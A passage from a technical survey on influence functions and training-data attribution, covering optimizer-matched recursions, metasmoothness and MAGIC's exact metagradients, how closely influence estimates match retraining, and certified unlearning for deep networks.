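Matching the recursion to the optimizer improved the estimates in every case, so part of the apparent failure of influence estimates comes from using the wrong recursion. The remaining error grew with the learning rate and the number of steps after removal. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, the AdamW recursion ranked examples almost perfectly when few steps remained, even at the highest learning rate. Deng and colleagues also derived an error estimate that grows with the square of the predicted displacement, as expected from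 the argument about M. Its rank correlation with the true errors was between 0.83 and 0.89.

Language models trained from scratch show a similar limit. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) differentiated exactly through the training of an 86-million-parameter model on web text and arithmetic. Working backward from the end of training, the derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. At 0.5%, it takes about 17,500 steps to grow by a factor of 10³⁸, which is close to the largest value a 32-bit floating-point number can hold. Over the full run of 30,518 steps, 44.7% of the scores overflowed.

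Limiting the size of the derivative prevented the overflow, but the scores still had rank correlations of only about 0.2 with retraining results. The method worked well over short stretches of training, with a median correlation of at least 0.86 in four 100-step stretches with a larger model. The correlation was −0.08 in a 400-step stretch with the smaller model, although the batch size also differed between the short and long stretches.

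The timing of a change also matters. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that even extremely small perturbations reliably make runs diverge during an early chaotic phase, and that this sensitivity falls quickly as training continues. Leaving an example out from the start perturbs the run during that phase. Starting from a late checkpoint avoids the phase, which may be another reason why short fine-tuning is easier to predict.

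### Predicting a distribution over training runs

Because training is random, Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat it as drawing a model from a probability distribution, and ask how removing a training example changes that distribution. They call this distributional training data attribution.

Researchers can estimate the new distribution by training several models with different random seeds and shifting each one by its predicted response to the removal. They can then compare the old and new averages, variances or entire distributions. In a small regression problem, removing one example barely changed the average prediction but made the predictions vary much more between runs. An ordinary influence ranking based on averages would miss that example.

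The limit theorem from the previous section justifies using influence functions for these shifts. As a run approaches a local minimum θ*, rₜ approaches the pseudoinverse estimate there, apart from a component in the zero-curvature directions. Besides finite β and M and the other conditions given earlier, the theorem assumes that:

- the learning rates have an infinite sum, but their squares have a finite sum, as with rates proportional to 1/t;
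- θₜ and rₜ both stay bounded during training;
- the gradient of the removed example's loss is bounded.

A constant learning rate violates the first condition. The second condition rules out unlimited growth in rₜ, the behavior that worried Schioppa and colleagues.

Part of the proof shows when rₜ stays bounded in an idealized version of training with infinitely small steps. It uses a Gronwall argument again, but with a different exponent. Near the final minimum, the Hessian differs from its limit by at most M times the remaining distance to θ*. The resulting bound on the growth contains

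exp(M × the remaining distance, added up over the rest of training),

where the summed learning rate measures time. This exponent can stay finite even though βS is infinite. Suppose M = 20 and the distance starts at 0.1 and shrinks exponentially at rate μ. The factor is about 7 if μ = 1 and about 10⁸⁷ if μ = 0.01. Slow convergence along flat directions can therefore make the bound useless, even when the theorem holds.

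A second theorem assumes that the final parameters follow a distribution concentrated near the lowest values of the loss. It also assumes that the first three derivatives of every loss are bounded, that the nonzero eigenvalues stay away from zero, and that the removed example has the same loss at every global minimum. Under these assumptions, influence functions give the best small, smooth shift from the old distribution to the new one. Real training may not produce such a distribution.

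The main test of leave-one-out prediction used a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. Mlodozeniec and colleagues retrained it without individual examples, using many random seeds, and compared its outputs with predictions from the training recursion. The correlation was close to zero for individual runs but approached 90% when they averaged over hundreds of seeds, even though the original and retrained models used different seeds.

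So many runs are necessary because the effect of removing one example can be small compared with the variation between runs. If removing an example shifts the average output by 10% of the standard deviation between runs, the shift reaches twice its standard error only with about 800 runs with the example and 800 without it. The result is weaker evidence about influence functions in large models because the network trained for only 580 steps and the predictions in this test came from the full recursion rather than the influence formula.

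### Do the two accounts conflict?

The two accounts agree about individual runs. In another version of their paper, Mlodozeniec and colleagues acknowledge that chaotic training can send a run to a completely different region of parameter space, even when every random choice is the same. Removing an example can also change when later examples appear. They argue that influence functions can still predict the distribution over runs, even when the functions fail to predict a particular run.

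One experiment removed the 5,000 CIFAR-10 images whose removal was predicted to reduce a vision transformer's validation loss the most. Choosing the images by their average influence over ten models improved accuracy more, on average, than choosing them separately for each seed. If the scores had mainly captured how each seed's own run would respond, choosing separately should have worked better.

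Schioppa and colleagues reject retraining from scratch as a test of influence functions, while Mlodozeniec and colleagues consider it a fair test if we average over enough runs. The concrete experiment supports averaging, at least for small networks and short training. The evidence is less encouraging for language models, where Lee and colleagues found almost no correlation between the rankings of individual blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers. Broad patterns did repeat, with worked examples and basic arithmetic facts overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks.

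Averaging influence predictions over seeds can also miss part of the true average change, even in theory. If runs on the double-well loss start at points spread evenly between −1 and 1, and removing an example adds −0.01 to the gradient, each minimum moves by about 0.005, as the influence function predicts. The top of the hump also moves, so about 0.5% of the runs end in the other well and shift by about 2. The true change in the average is therefore about 0.015, three times the prediction. Averaging the predictions over any number of seeds still gives about 0.005, even though the limit theorem holds for every run that does not start exactly at the top of the hump.

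## Training procedures that respond smoothly to data weights

The previous sections examined whether influence estimates work for a given training procedure. Researchers can also choose a procedure for which these estimates work. Let f(w) be a measurement, such as test loss, of the final parameters produced by training with a vector of data weights w. A derivative of f predicts the effect of changing the weights only if f is smooth in w.

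### Measuring metasmoothness

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, call this property metasmoothness. Their definition covers any continuous input z to training, including data weights, pixel values and learning rates, and they call the derivative of f in z the metagradient. To see how fast it changes in a direction v, they train three times, with inputs z, z + hv and z + 2hv for a small h, and compute

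|f(z + 2hv) − 2f(z + hv) + f(z)| / h².

If v has length 1 and the metagradient changes by at most B per unit of movement in z, this number is at most B. B is therefore a smoothness constant for f, as β is for the loss.

The number is hard to interpret and depends on the chosen measurement, so Engstrom and colleagues also define an empirical version that uses only the trained parameters. Let a be the change in the parameters from the first run to the second, and b the change from the second to the third. Then

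Ŝ = Σᵢ dᵢ · sign(aᵢ) · sign(bᵢ) / Σᵢ dᵢ, where dᵢ = |aᵢ + bᵢ|.

Ŝ is a weighted average over parameters, where each parameter counts as +1 if it kept moving in the same direction and −1 if it reversed. With a = (0.3, 0.2, −0.1) and b = (0.3, −0.1, −0.1), the weights are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2. The second parameter reversed, so Ŝ = (0.6 − 0.1 + 0.2)/0.9 ≈ 0.78. The maximum is 1, and Ŝ would be about 0 if the three trained models were unrelated random draws.

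The estimate ignores the size of the changes. A parameter that ends at 0, 0.001 and 1 in the three runs counts as perfectly smooth, although its rate of change grew about a thousandfold. A high Ŝ therefore puts no limit on B.

Smoothness in θ is neither sufficient nor necessary for metasmoothness. The double-well loss from earlier has finite β and M on any bounded interval, but a tiny change in the data can send a run that starts near the hump into the other well. Conversely, the loss ½θ² − 0.1θ + 0.2·max(0, θ − 0.05) has its minimum at a kink. If we multiply the kinked term by a data weight, the minimum stays at 0.05 for every weight above 0.25, so it responds smoothly to small changes in the weight around 1.

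### Making a ResNet metasmooth

Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training procedures were usually not metasmooth and often had infinite metagradients. They therefore try combinations of changes to a procedure, drawn from a fixed set, and keep the one with the highest Ŝ.

They tested this on ResNet-9, a small image network, trained on CIFAR-10. They varied the pixels of 1,000 random training images, not the data weights, and measured Ŝ along a single random direction. They also changed the batch size, the network's width, the position of batch normalization and the scale of the final layer's output. Normalizing before the activation function instead of after it and scaling down the output were both crucial. Wider networks were also smoother.

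"Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent" reports that making training metasmooth reduces accuracy only slightly. The most accurate procedures were not always metasmooth, but the smoothest ones came close to the best accuracy. Estimated metasmoothness also strongly predicted how much following metagradients could raise the validation loss, so the estimate is useful even though it is crude.

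A later experiment also removed the kinks of ReLU and max-pooling by using GELU and average pooling instead. The smoothed network reached 92.4% accuracy, compared with 92.8% for the standard version.

### Exact gradients through a whole run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, apply this idea to data attribution. They fix the initialization, the data order and every other random choice, so that the trained model depends only on the data weights. They then compute the exact derivative of a test loss with respect to every data weight and predict the effect of removing a group of examples S as

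f(without S) − f(all data) ≈ −Σ ∂f/∂wⱼ, with the sum over j in S.

The derivative is the one that the recursion in the previous section gives, but MAGIC works backward. For plain gradient descent, it starts with Δ_T, the gradient of the test loss at the final parameters, and repeats

Δₜ = (I − ηₜHₜ)Δₜ₊₁.

For each batch that contained example j, the method adds −(ηₜ/B)∇ℓⱼ(θₜ)ᵀΔₜ₊₁ to that example's score, where B is the batch size. Unlike the forward recursion, one backward pass scores every training example, but only for one test quantity.

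The backward pass needs the parameters from every training step, in reverse order, and storing them all would take too much space. The REPLAY algorithm saves a few checkpoints and reruns training from them to recover the rest. With 10,000 steps and a branching factor of 10, it stores about 40 states at a time and repeats training about four times.

Researchers test the predictions by removing many random subsets of the training data, retraining with the same random choices, and calculating the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in test loss. The table gives averages over test examples.

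| Source | Model and data | MAGIC | Earlier methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma-2B, instructions | 0.97 | no better than chance |
| Quirke and colleagues | GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.98 | 0.39, 0.26 and 0.18 |
| Chen and colleagues | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10, ten seeds | 0.91 | – |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-2-style model, short stories | 0.995 | – |

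Ilyas and Engstrom compared MAGIC with EK-FAC and with TRAK, which replaces the network with a linear approximation around its final parameters. The GPT-2 result comes from *Bergson*, in which Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used a separate implementation and retrained the model 400 times. Their 0.39 is for SOURCE, which divides training into a few segments and treats the curvature and gradients as constant within each. EK-FAC scored 0.26, and TrackStar, which compresses gradients to save space, scored 0.18. The last two rows come from *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026). The first two and last two rows show results for removing a random 1% of the data.

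The gap is large, but the test favors MAGIC. Because the random choices are fixed, part of each measured change is specific to one run. MAGIC follows that run step by step, while EK-FAC uses only the run's final parameters. The table does not show how the methods would compare at predicting an average over many runs.

MAGIC also takes a lot of compute when there are many test examples, because each one needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much compute as training. Chen and colleagues reduce the number of passes by attributing weighted combinations of test losses. With 50 passes for 500 CIFAR-10 images, their better method for predicting the results of retraining reached a correlation of 0.34, compared with 0.91 for all 500 passes.

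### When no additive score can work

MAGIC is additive: it gives each example one score and predicts the effect of removing a group by adding up the group's scores. Ilyas and Engstrom argue that no additive method can predict well for training procedures that are not smooth in the data weights. They do not prove this but cite *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022).

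The basic obstacle takes only two examples. Let f₀ be the test loss with all the data, f₁ and f₂ the losses after removing one example or the other, and f₁₂ the loss after removing both. The interaction between the examples is

I = f₀ − f₁ − f₂ + f₁₂.

The same combination is zero for any additive prediction. Combining the four prediction errors in this way therefore gives a quantity of magnitude |I|, so at least one error has magnitude |I|/4 or larger.

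Suppose two documents state the same fact, and either is enough for the model to learn it. Removing only one doesn't change the test loss, but removing both raises it by 1. Then I = 1, and every additive method is wrong by at least 0.25 in at least one of the four cases (removing neither document, the first, the second, or both). Saunshi and colleagues use Fourier analysis to study all subsets of the training data at once, and show how to estimate the error of the best additive predictor without fitting it.

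Smoothness in the data weights limits this problem because it keeps |I| at or below the constant B for f. But a procedure can be non-smooth without any interaction. If f is w₁ rounded to the nearest whole number, it jumps at w₁ = ½, yet an additive score exactly predicts the effect of removing any set of examples. The impossibility therefore holds for procedures with strong interactions, which non-smooth procedures can have but need not.

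Additive scores can also fail when the loss is smooth. The loss f = (1 − w₁)(1 − w₂) is smooth, with B = 1, and reproduces the two-document example. Its derivative at full weight is zero for both documents, so MAGIC would predict no effect from removing both, but removing them raises the loss from 0 to 1. Additive scores work only if B is small compared with the effects they predict.

### Adam's square root

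Adam divides each parameter's update by the square root of v, a running average of that parameter's squared gradients. The derivative of √v is 1/(2√v), which grows without limit as v approaches zero. At v = 10⁻¹⁶ it is 50 million. If a parameter has never had a nonzero gradient, v is zero and automatic differentiation can multiply infinity by zero. The result is undefined and spreads to other scores.

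Adam's usual safeguard against dividing by zero does not fix this, because it adds a small constant ε after taking the square root. The fix is a second constant inside the root:

update = −η · m / (√(v + ε_root) + ε),

where m is a running average of the gradients. The derivative of the root is then at most 1/(2√ε_root), or 500 for ε_root = 10⁻⁶. The documentation of Optax, a library of optimizers, lists both constants and notes that differentiating through Adam requires the one inside the root.

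A larger ε_root makes this derivative smaller but also changes how the model learns, because it shrinks the updates to parameters with small gradients. For a parameter with a steady gradient of 0.001, the update falls to about 71% of normal at ε_root = 10⁻⁶, 10% at 10⁻⁴ and 1% at 10⁻². Engstrom and colleagues also found that a much larger ε_root than the one they chose made training less smooth. They chose ε_root and the learning rate together by measuring metasmoothness.

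### Tests on models learning arithmetic

Lee and colleagues tested MAGIC on language models that were learning a new skill. Half of the training data was web text and half was arithmetic, including problems that multiply and then add. The test set had 200 problems that add and then multiply, an order that never appeared in training. Models trained without arithmetic solved none of them, while the main model, with 152 million parameters, solved all 200 problems a third of the way through training.

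As the previous section described, scores for a full run failed to predict retraining, but scores for 100-step stretches predicted it well. The median correlation was 0.99 before the main model could solve any test problems, 0.86 when it could solve 17, and 0.99 when it could solve 89 and 174. The derivative can therefore be informative before accuracy starts to rise, because the loss on the test problems is already changing.

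With a smaller model of 86 million parameters, the results depended heavily on the training recipe:

| Setting | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|
| ε_root = 0 | scores not finite |
| ε_root = 10⁻⁶ | 0.96 |
| Muon optimizer instead of AdamW | 0.84 |
| 256 blocks of text per step, 100 steps | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| 256 blocks per step, 200 steps | 0.28 |
| 256 blocks per step, 400 steps | −0.08 |
| 64 blocks per step | 0.08 |
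| 512 blocks per step, 25 steps | 0.97 to 0.99 |

At a fixed batch size, longer stretches gave worse predictions. The effect of batch size is less clear because the stretches with large batches also had fewer steps.

With ε_root raised to 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻², the smaller model solved no test problems, compared with 189 under the ordinary recipe. The shrinking updates described above probably explain this. No value that Lee and colleagues tried both preserved learning and gave stable scores for the full run. A smooth procedure therefore worked for short stretches of this training, but not for training from scratch.

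*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) also differentiates through segments of training instead of whole runs to choose data weights. The scores from a segment leave out what the model learned before the segment began. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training normally for a few hundred steps and treating the result as the starting point, which has the same limitation. They found this was enough to make training smooth, perhaps because it skips the early chaotic phase.

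### Does the answer apply to the model people use?

An exact derivative for a modified training procedure may not be accurate for the original. The best evidence comes from a data poisoning experiment by Engstrom and colleagues, who used metagradients to alter 1,000 of 40,000 training images to make a smoothed network as inaccurate as possible. Its accuracy fell from 92.4% to 78%. The same images lowered the standard network's accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6%, so about 70% of the damage carried over. That is a substantial share, but the experiment tested a large, deliberately harmful change and does not show that the scores of individual examples would carry over as well.

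The objection is weaker for fine-tuning, where the main change can be a small ε_root (10⁻⁸ in Ilyas and Engstrom's GPT-2 experiment). Someone who plans to attribute a model's behavior can also use the smooth procedure from the start, so that they study the model they deploy.

Fixing one run also narrows the question to why that particular model behaves as it does. Lee and colleagues found that rankings of text blocks did not carry over to other runs. Averaging first-order predictions over many seeds can miss runs that jump to a different solution, although Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging perfect predictions would give a perfect prediction of the average. The tests also remove examples by setting their weights to zero and keeping everything else in place. Deleting the examples from the dataset could change the later batches, which these predictions do not cover.

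### Removing a lot of data

Even an exact derivative describes only small changes in the data weights. Removing k examples moves w a distance of √k, so the prediction error is at most Bk/2. Chen and colleagues observed that the scores for a test example average close to zero, so the predicted effect of removing k random examples grows only as √k. Increasing the removal from 1% to 5% of the data therefore more than doubles the ratio of the error bound to the predicted effect.

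In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the correlation fell from 0.91 to 0.78 when they removed 5% instead of 1%. For the language model it stayed above 0.99, so the rate of decline depends on the training run. Ilyas and Engstrom also saw accuracy fall as they removed up to 20%, which they attribute to curvature in the data weights.

Influence scores can help choose which training data to remove even when they cannot predict the exact effect of removing it. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on text that included biosecurity material and used MAGIC to score each token. Retraining without the 10% of tokens scored as most helpful raised the loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when a random 10% were removed.

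Lee and colleagues found a sharper limit when they deleted whole categories of training data. Worked examples were overrepresented at both extremes of the scores, but their average score was close to zero, so adding up the scores would suggest that the category had little overall effect. But when they deleted all the worked examples and trained for eight passes through the remaining data, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 after a random deletion of the same size. This is not a direct test of the derivative, because the deletion runs were much longer than the 100 steps that the scores covered. It does show that a sum of accurate local scores can be very misleading about the value of a whole category.

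## How well influence estimates match retraining

The most direct test of an influence estimate is to remove the training example, retrain the model and compare the actual change with the estimate. Researchers have run this test on trained networks since 2017, and the results range from close agreement to none. When the estimates fail, the Hessian may have changed too much between the original and retrained models. A nearly singular Hessian, a crude approximation of it, incomplete training or random variation between runs can also reduce agreement.

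### A small convolutional network

Koh and Liang tested a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters and tanh activations, trained on a tenth of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. After 500,000 steps the network had not converged, and its Hessian was not positive definite, so they added damping of 0.01. For one misclassified test image, they removed each of the 100 training images with the largest influence on it, one at a time, and retrained for 30,000 steps from the trained parameters. The Pearson correlation between predicted and actual changes in test loss was 0.86.

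Influence estimates can therefore be useful even when the classical assumptions fail. But several features of the test made success more likely. Tanh has no kinks, and starting from the trained parameters keeps the model near the point where the derivatives apply. The extra steps would have changed the test loss even if nothing had been removed, but a change common to all 100 runs does not affect a correlation.

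Choosing the most influential images also raises the correlation, because large effects stand out from noise. Perfect predictions would have a correlation of 0.95 with the measurements if the true effects varied three times as much as the noise, but only 0.29 if they varied 0.3 times as much.

### Depth, width and weight decay

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether this success extends to other networks. They began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, because the networks trained on it are small enough that the exact Hessian can be inverted. They trained each network for 60,000 steps, then removed influential examples one at a time and trained for another 7,500 steps.

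With one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation between the effects predicted by influence estimates and those measured by retraining was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Increasing the width from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. The correlation also fell considerably in networks with eight layers.

Basu and colleagues attributed the effect of depth partly to curvature, because sharpness rose as the networks got deeper. However, the error bound depends on M, not on sharpness.

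In one deep network, raising the weight decay from 0.03 to 0.075 lowered the sharpness and raised the correlation with retraining from 0.47 to 0.72. But weight decay also adds to every eigenvalue of the Hessian. If the smallest eigenvalue, μ, equals the weight decay, this increase lowers the factor 1/μ³ in the error bound about 16-fold. Stronger weight decay also shrinks the weights, which can reduce M. The experiment therefore doesn't show which of these changes raised the correlation.

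Without weight decay, the small network's Hessian was singular, so the estimate used damping of 0.001. The predicted parameter changes differed from the actual ones much more than they did with weight decay. Either the nearly singular Hessian or short retraining could explain this. In a direction of curvature 0.001, the damped formula predicts a shift of 500 times the removed gradient. Plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001 would move the parameters by only about 7.5 times that gradient in 7,500 steps.

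Basu and colleagues then tested larger networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table gives rank correlations for the test image with the highest loss, using the 40 most influential training images.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
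| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The larger networks usually did worse, but weight decay did not always help. On CIFAR-10, three of the five networks had higher correlations without it. Each entry comes from a single test image, and with 40 removals, a correlation below about 0.31 is hard to distinguish from chance.

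The accuracy of the estimates also depended on the choice of images. Switching to a test image with median loss lowered the correlation for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 from 0.36 to 0.09. In the small network, the estimates were much less accurate for training images with low influence scores. The smoothness of the training loss is the same for every test image, so it cannot explain these differences by itself, although some test gradients may depend more on flat directions.

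### The ImageNet control

Basu and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images. For each of two test images, they removed the 50 most influential training images one at a time and trained for two more passes through the data. The correlations between the influence estimates and the retraining results were all below 0.15.

Two more passes of training, with no images removed, lowered the loss on one test image from 2.63 to about 1.96 and raised the loss on the other from 0.08 to about 0.15. Removing one image in 1.2 million probably has a much smaller effect. Continued training would not lower the correlation if it changed every model equally, but the retrained models also varied a lot. This test therefore provides little evidence about smoothness, because the measured effects were unreliable.

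### The dispute over the cause

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no significant effect of width or depth on the correlation. They report in the text that sharpness rose significantly with both, but a figure caption reports no significant difference. They conclude that sharpness does not explain the failures and that the method of testing may be at fault.

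But unlike in the original experiment, Epifano and colleagues retrained only the last layer and computed influence only for its parameters. With the other layers frozen, this is close to logistic regression on fixed features, for which influence estimates tend to work well however many frozen layers there are. Their result therefore does not show that depth is harmless when every layer can change.

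They criticize two parts of the standard test:

- **Rank correlation:** They show two networks with a correlation of about 0.85, one on Iris and one on MNIST. The predicted effects were close to the actual ones on Iris, apart from scale, but differed greatly on MNIST.
- **Retraining from the trained parameters:** On Iris, the test loss settled smoothly during retraining. On MNIST it jumped sharply, which they take as a sign that the model had left its original minimum.

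Basu and colleagues had checked the second point by also retraining from scratch, and found similar correlations. A jump in test loss can also come from large training steps, so it does not prove that the model reached a different minimum.

Epifano and colleagues also suggest that a first-order estimate may be too coarse for large datasets, because each example has so little weight. But a smaller change in weight should make the estimate more accurate relative to the effect. The effect does become harder to distinguish from random variation, but that is a problem with the measurement rather than the estimate.

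The two studies agree about larger networks. In ten repeats on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Epifano and colleagues found a significant correlation only for a small fully connected network on MNIST. They could not determine exactly where or why the testing procedure fails.

Later work has made this dispute largely obsolete. Bae and colleagues traced most of the mismatch to differences between what the formula and retraining compute. Schioppa and colleagues found that influence estimates fade as training continues, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues pointed to random variation between runs.

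### Finding relevant text in language models

Sindlinger and colleagues ran a controlled test of influence functions in language model pretraining. They trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. For each of four grammatical patterns, they also trained a model on the same corpus without the sentences that contained the pattern.

Comparing models trained with and without certain sentences showed whether the models had learned the pattern from those sentences. One test involved words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation. When choosing the correct sentence from a pair, where chance is 50%, the largest model was right 86% of the time, compared with 54% for the model trained without such sentences.

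They then took the test sentences that only the full model got right and checked whether they could find the removed sentences using influence scores. To isolate the pattern, they ranked each training sentence by its influence on the correct test sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one. The table shows how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the pattern or fact under the best influence method for each.

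| Pattern or fact | Share of the top ten |
|---|---|
| "There are" with a quantifier, as in "there are few cars" | up to 86% |
| Words that need a negation | up to 51% |
| Questions such as "which girls ran?" | up to 51% |
| Reflexives such as "himself" | up to 30% |
| Facts, general corpus | up to 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | up to 26% |

BM25, a standard keyword search, scored 100% on reflexives and matched the best influence method on the questions, but did worse on everything else. K-FAC was the best influence method for grammar, TrackStar was the best for facts, and a method that ignored curvature was the weakest overall. Even approximate information about curvature therefore seems to help.

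The results for facts are harder to interpret. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy by only 3.7 percentage points on the general corpus and 3.2 on Wikipedia, so the models must have learned many of these facts from other text. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the highest-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France. Such a sentence may have influenced the answer, in which case the test wrongly counts its high rank as a mistake.

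Sindlinger and colleagues used one random seed for each setting. They also divided the scores by the lengths of the gradients, which removes information about the size of each effect. The experiment therefore tests whether influence functions find relevant text, but not whether they predict how much accuracy will fall when that text is removed.

### A failure unrelated to smoothness

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* describes a failure with a different cause. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, on invented facts, so they knew which documents taught each one. In one task, the model learned new functions that always return the same value.

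With one document per function, the attribution method TRAK found the right document 88% of the time. With 50 documents per function, only 7% of its 50 highest-ranked documents were correct. The accuracy of EK-FAC, another method, fell from 70% to 45% with the same change. Adding irrelevant documents that resembled the test questions reduced TRAK's accuracy to zero.

The main problem was the loss used to compute the gradients. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is 1 − p times the gradient of the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)). At p = 0.99, the cross-entropy gradient is 100 times smaller. Tokens the model has learned well therefore contribute almost nothing to the score, even if they state the fact in question.

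Switching to log-odds gradients and averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the share of right documents found by a method that uses no Hessian from 7% to nearly 100%. Because this fix did not involve a Hessian, a changing or singular Hessian cannot explain the earlier failure. On a harder task involving rules for sorting objects, the best method found only 55% of the right documents, so other problems remained.

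The change also helped in a retraining test on real-world facts. The researchers removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained the model eight times and measured the average drop in accuracy. For the largest removals, log-odds gradients increased the drop from 8% to 40% with TRAK. Using both changes increased it from 30% to 46% with EK-FAC.

### Ranking examples and predicting effects

Good results at finding relevant text do not confirm the error bounds, because the tests differ in how much the scores have to get right:

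| Test | What the scores have to get right |
|---|---|
| Finding documents known to be relevant | Relevant documents rank near the top |
| Removing the top documents and retraining | The chosen group has a large combined effect |
| Rank correlation with retraining | The order of the effects |
| Pearson correlation with retraining | The relative sizes of the effects |
| Error in the predicted change | The sign and size of each effect |

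Suppose removing each of three training examples separately changes the test loss by 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003, and the predicted changes are 1, 2 and 3. The Pearson and Spearman correlations are both perfect, but every prediction is 1,000 times too large. If all three predictions are zero instead, the errors are at most 0.003, but the predictions cannot rank the examples. An error bound limits the size of the error, so how well the predictions rank examples does not show whether the bound holds.

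A method that correctly predicts the effect of removing a document can be poor at finding relevant documents. If 50 documents contain the same fact, removing any one of them may change almost nothing. A correct leave-one-out estimate would then be close to zero for all 50, and irrelevant documents could easily rank above them.

The log-odds method avoids this partly by departing from the influence formula. Removing a document from training removes its cross-entropy gradient, so the derivation requires that gradient. The method ranks documents better with a different gradient, but the original formula's error bounds then do not apply.

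### Separating the possible causes

The clearest evidence on crude Hessian approximations comes from a small-network experiment by Hong and colleagues. They replaced the exact Hessian H step by step with approximations that take less compute, and averaged the retraining results over 50 seeds. The table shows how much of the total loss of accuracy came from each step in an eight-layer network, after different numbers of passes through the data. K-FAC assumes that a layer's inputs are independent of the gradients at its outputs, and EK-FAC corrects some of the resulting error in the eigenvalues.

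| Step | 10 passes | 100 passes | 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Ignore curvature between layers | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Use EK-FAC within each layer | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| Replace EK-FAC with K-FAC | 18% | 24% | 39% |

A larger error in the Hessian does not always reduce accuracy more. After 10 passes, the first step caused 3.5% of the total approximation error but 72% of the lost accuracy, while the last step caused 60% of the error and 18% of the lost accuracy.

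Hong and colleagues also found that accuracy fell with depth even when they used the exact Hessian. Crude approximations of the Hessian therefore cannot fully explain this drop, and random variation is an unlikely explanation because the results were averaged over 50 seeds. But they trained the networks for 100 passes at every depth, so the deeper ones may have been further from a minimum. They also removed half the data at a time, which is a large change for a first-order estimate.

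In Quirke and colleagues' test on GPT-2, a larger model, MAGIC ranked the effects of retraining almost perfectly, while EK-FAC did much worse. Both methods predicted the same retraining results, so neither random variation nor a strongly nonlinear response to the data weights can explain the gap. EK-FAC must lose accuracy because it uses only the final parameters or because it approximates the curvature.

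SOURCE, which uses several checkpoints, matched retraining better than EK-FAC did, so information from earlier in training appears to help. Its advantage could come from accounting for changes in the Hessian during training or for training that stops before reaching a minimum, and the comparison does not separate these two causes.

It is also hard to tell a changing Hessian from a nearly singular one, because weight decay affects both. If training reached a minimum and the Hessian is still invertible, we can check directly by taking the undamped Newton step for removing an example and measuring the gradient of the loss on the remaining examples at the new point. That gradient is zero if the Hessian stayed constant and the step crossed no kinks, however small the eigenvalues are. A large gradient would show that the Hessian changed along the step or that the step crossed kinks. In a network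 as small as those for Iris, this check would take only one extra gradient calculation per removed example.

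## Certificates for data deletion and for the stability of scores

An influence estimate can rank training examples well even if nobody knows β or M. But a certificate requires their numerical values, because they determine how much noise to add or how wide an interval to report. The guarantee may be false if the values are too low, and too weak to use if they are high enough to be safe.

### From an error bound to a certificate

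Certified unlearning has three steps: estimate the retrained model, bound the error of the estimate, and add random noise in proportion to the bound. The definition by Guo and colleagues limited a ratio of probabilities to e^ε. Later work usually allows a small exception δ as well. For every set T of possible models,

Pr[unlearned model is in T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[reference model is in T] + δ,

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. The reference is a model retrained without the deleted data, with the same kind of noise added. Smaller values of ε and δ give a stronger guarantee, while δ = 1 allows anything.

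Suppose the estimate is at most Δ from the retrained model. If we add independent Gaussian noise to every parameter, a standard deviation of

σ = (Δ/ε) √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

is enough for ε up to 1. The noise turns each model into a cloud, and two clouds are hard to tell apart if they are much wider than the distance between their centers. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, σ is 4.84Δ.

This makes the guarantee sensitive to M, since the Newton-step bound is proportional to M. If the true M is ten times the assumed value and the true error is ten times the assumed Δ, the centers are about two standard deviations apart, and the smallest δ that works with ε = 1 is about 0.53.

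### A certificate for deep networks

Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, certified deletion for strongly convex losses and wrote that similar guarantees could not be realized for deep networks. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, tried to provide one without assuming convexity. They assume that each example's loss has finite β and M, and they make two changes to the usual method:

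- Training keeps the parameter vector within a ball of radius C by projecting it back after each step.
- The Newton step uses damping λ larger than the norm of H_R, the Hessian of the retained loss, so that the damped matrix has only positive eigenvalues.

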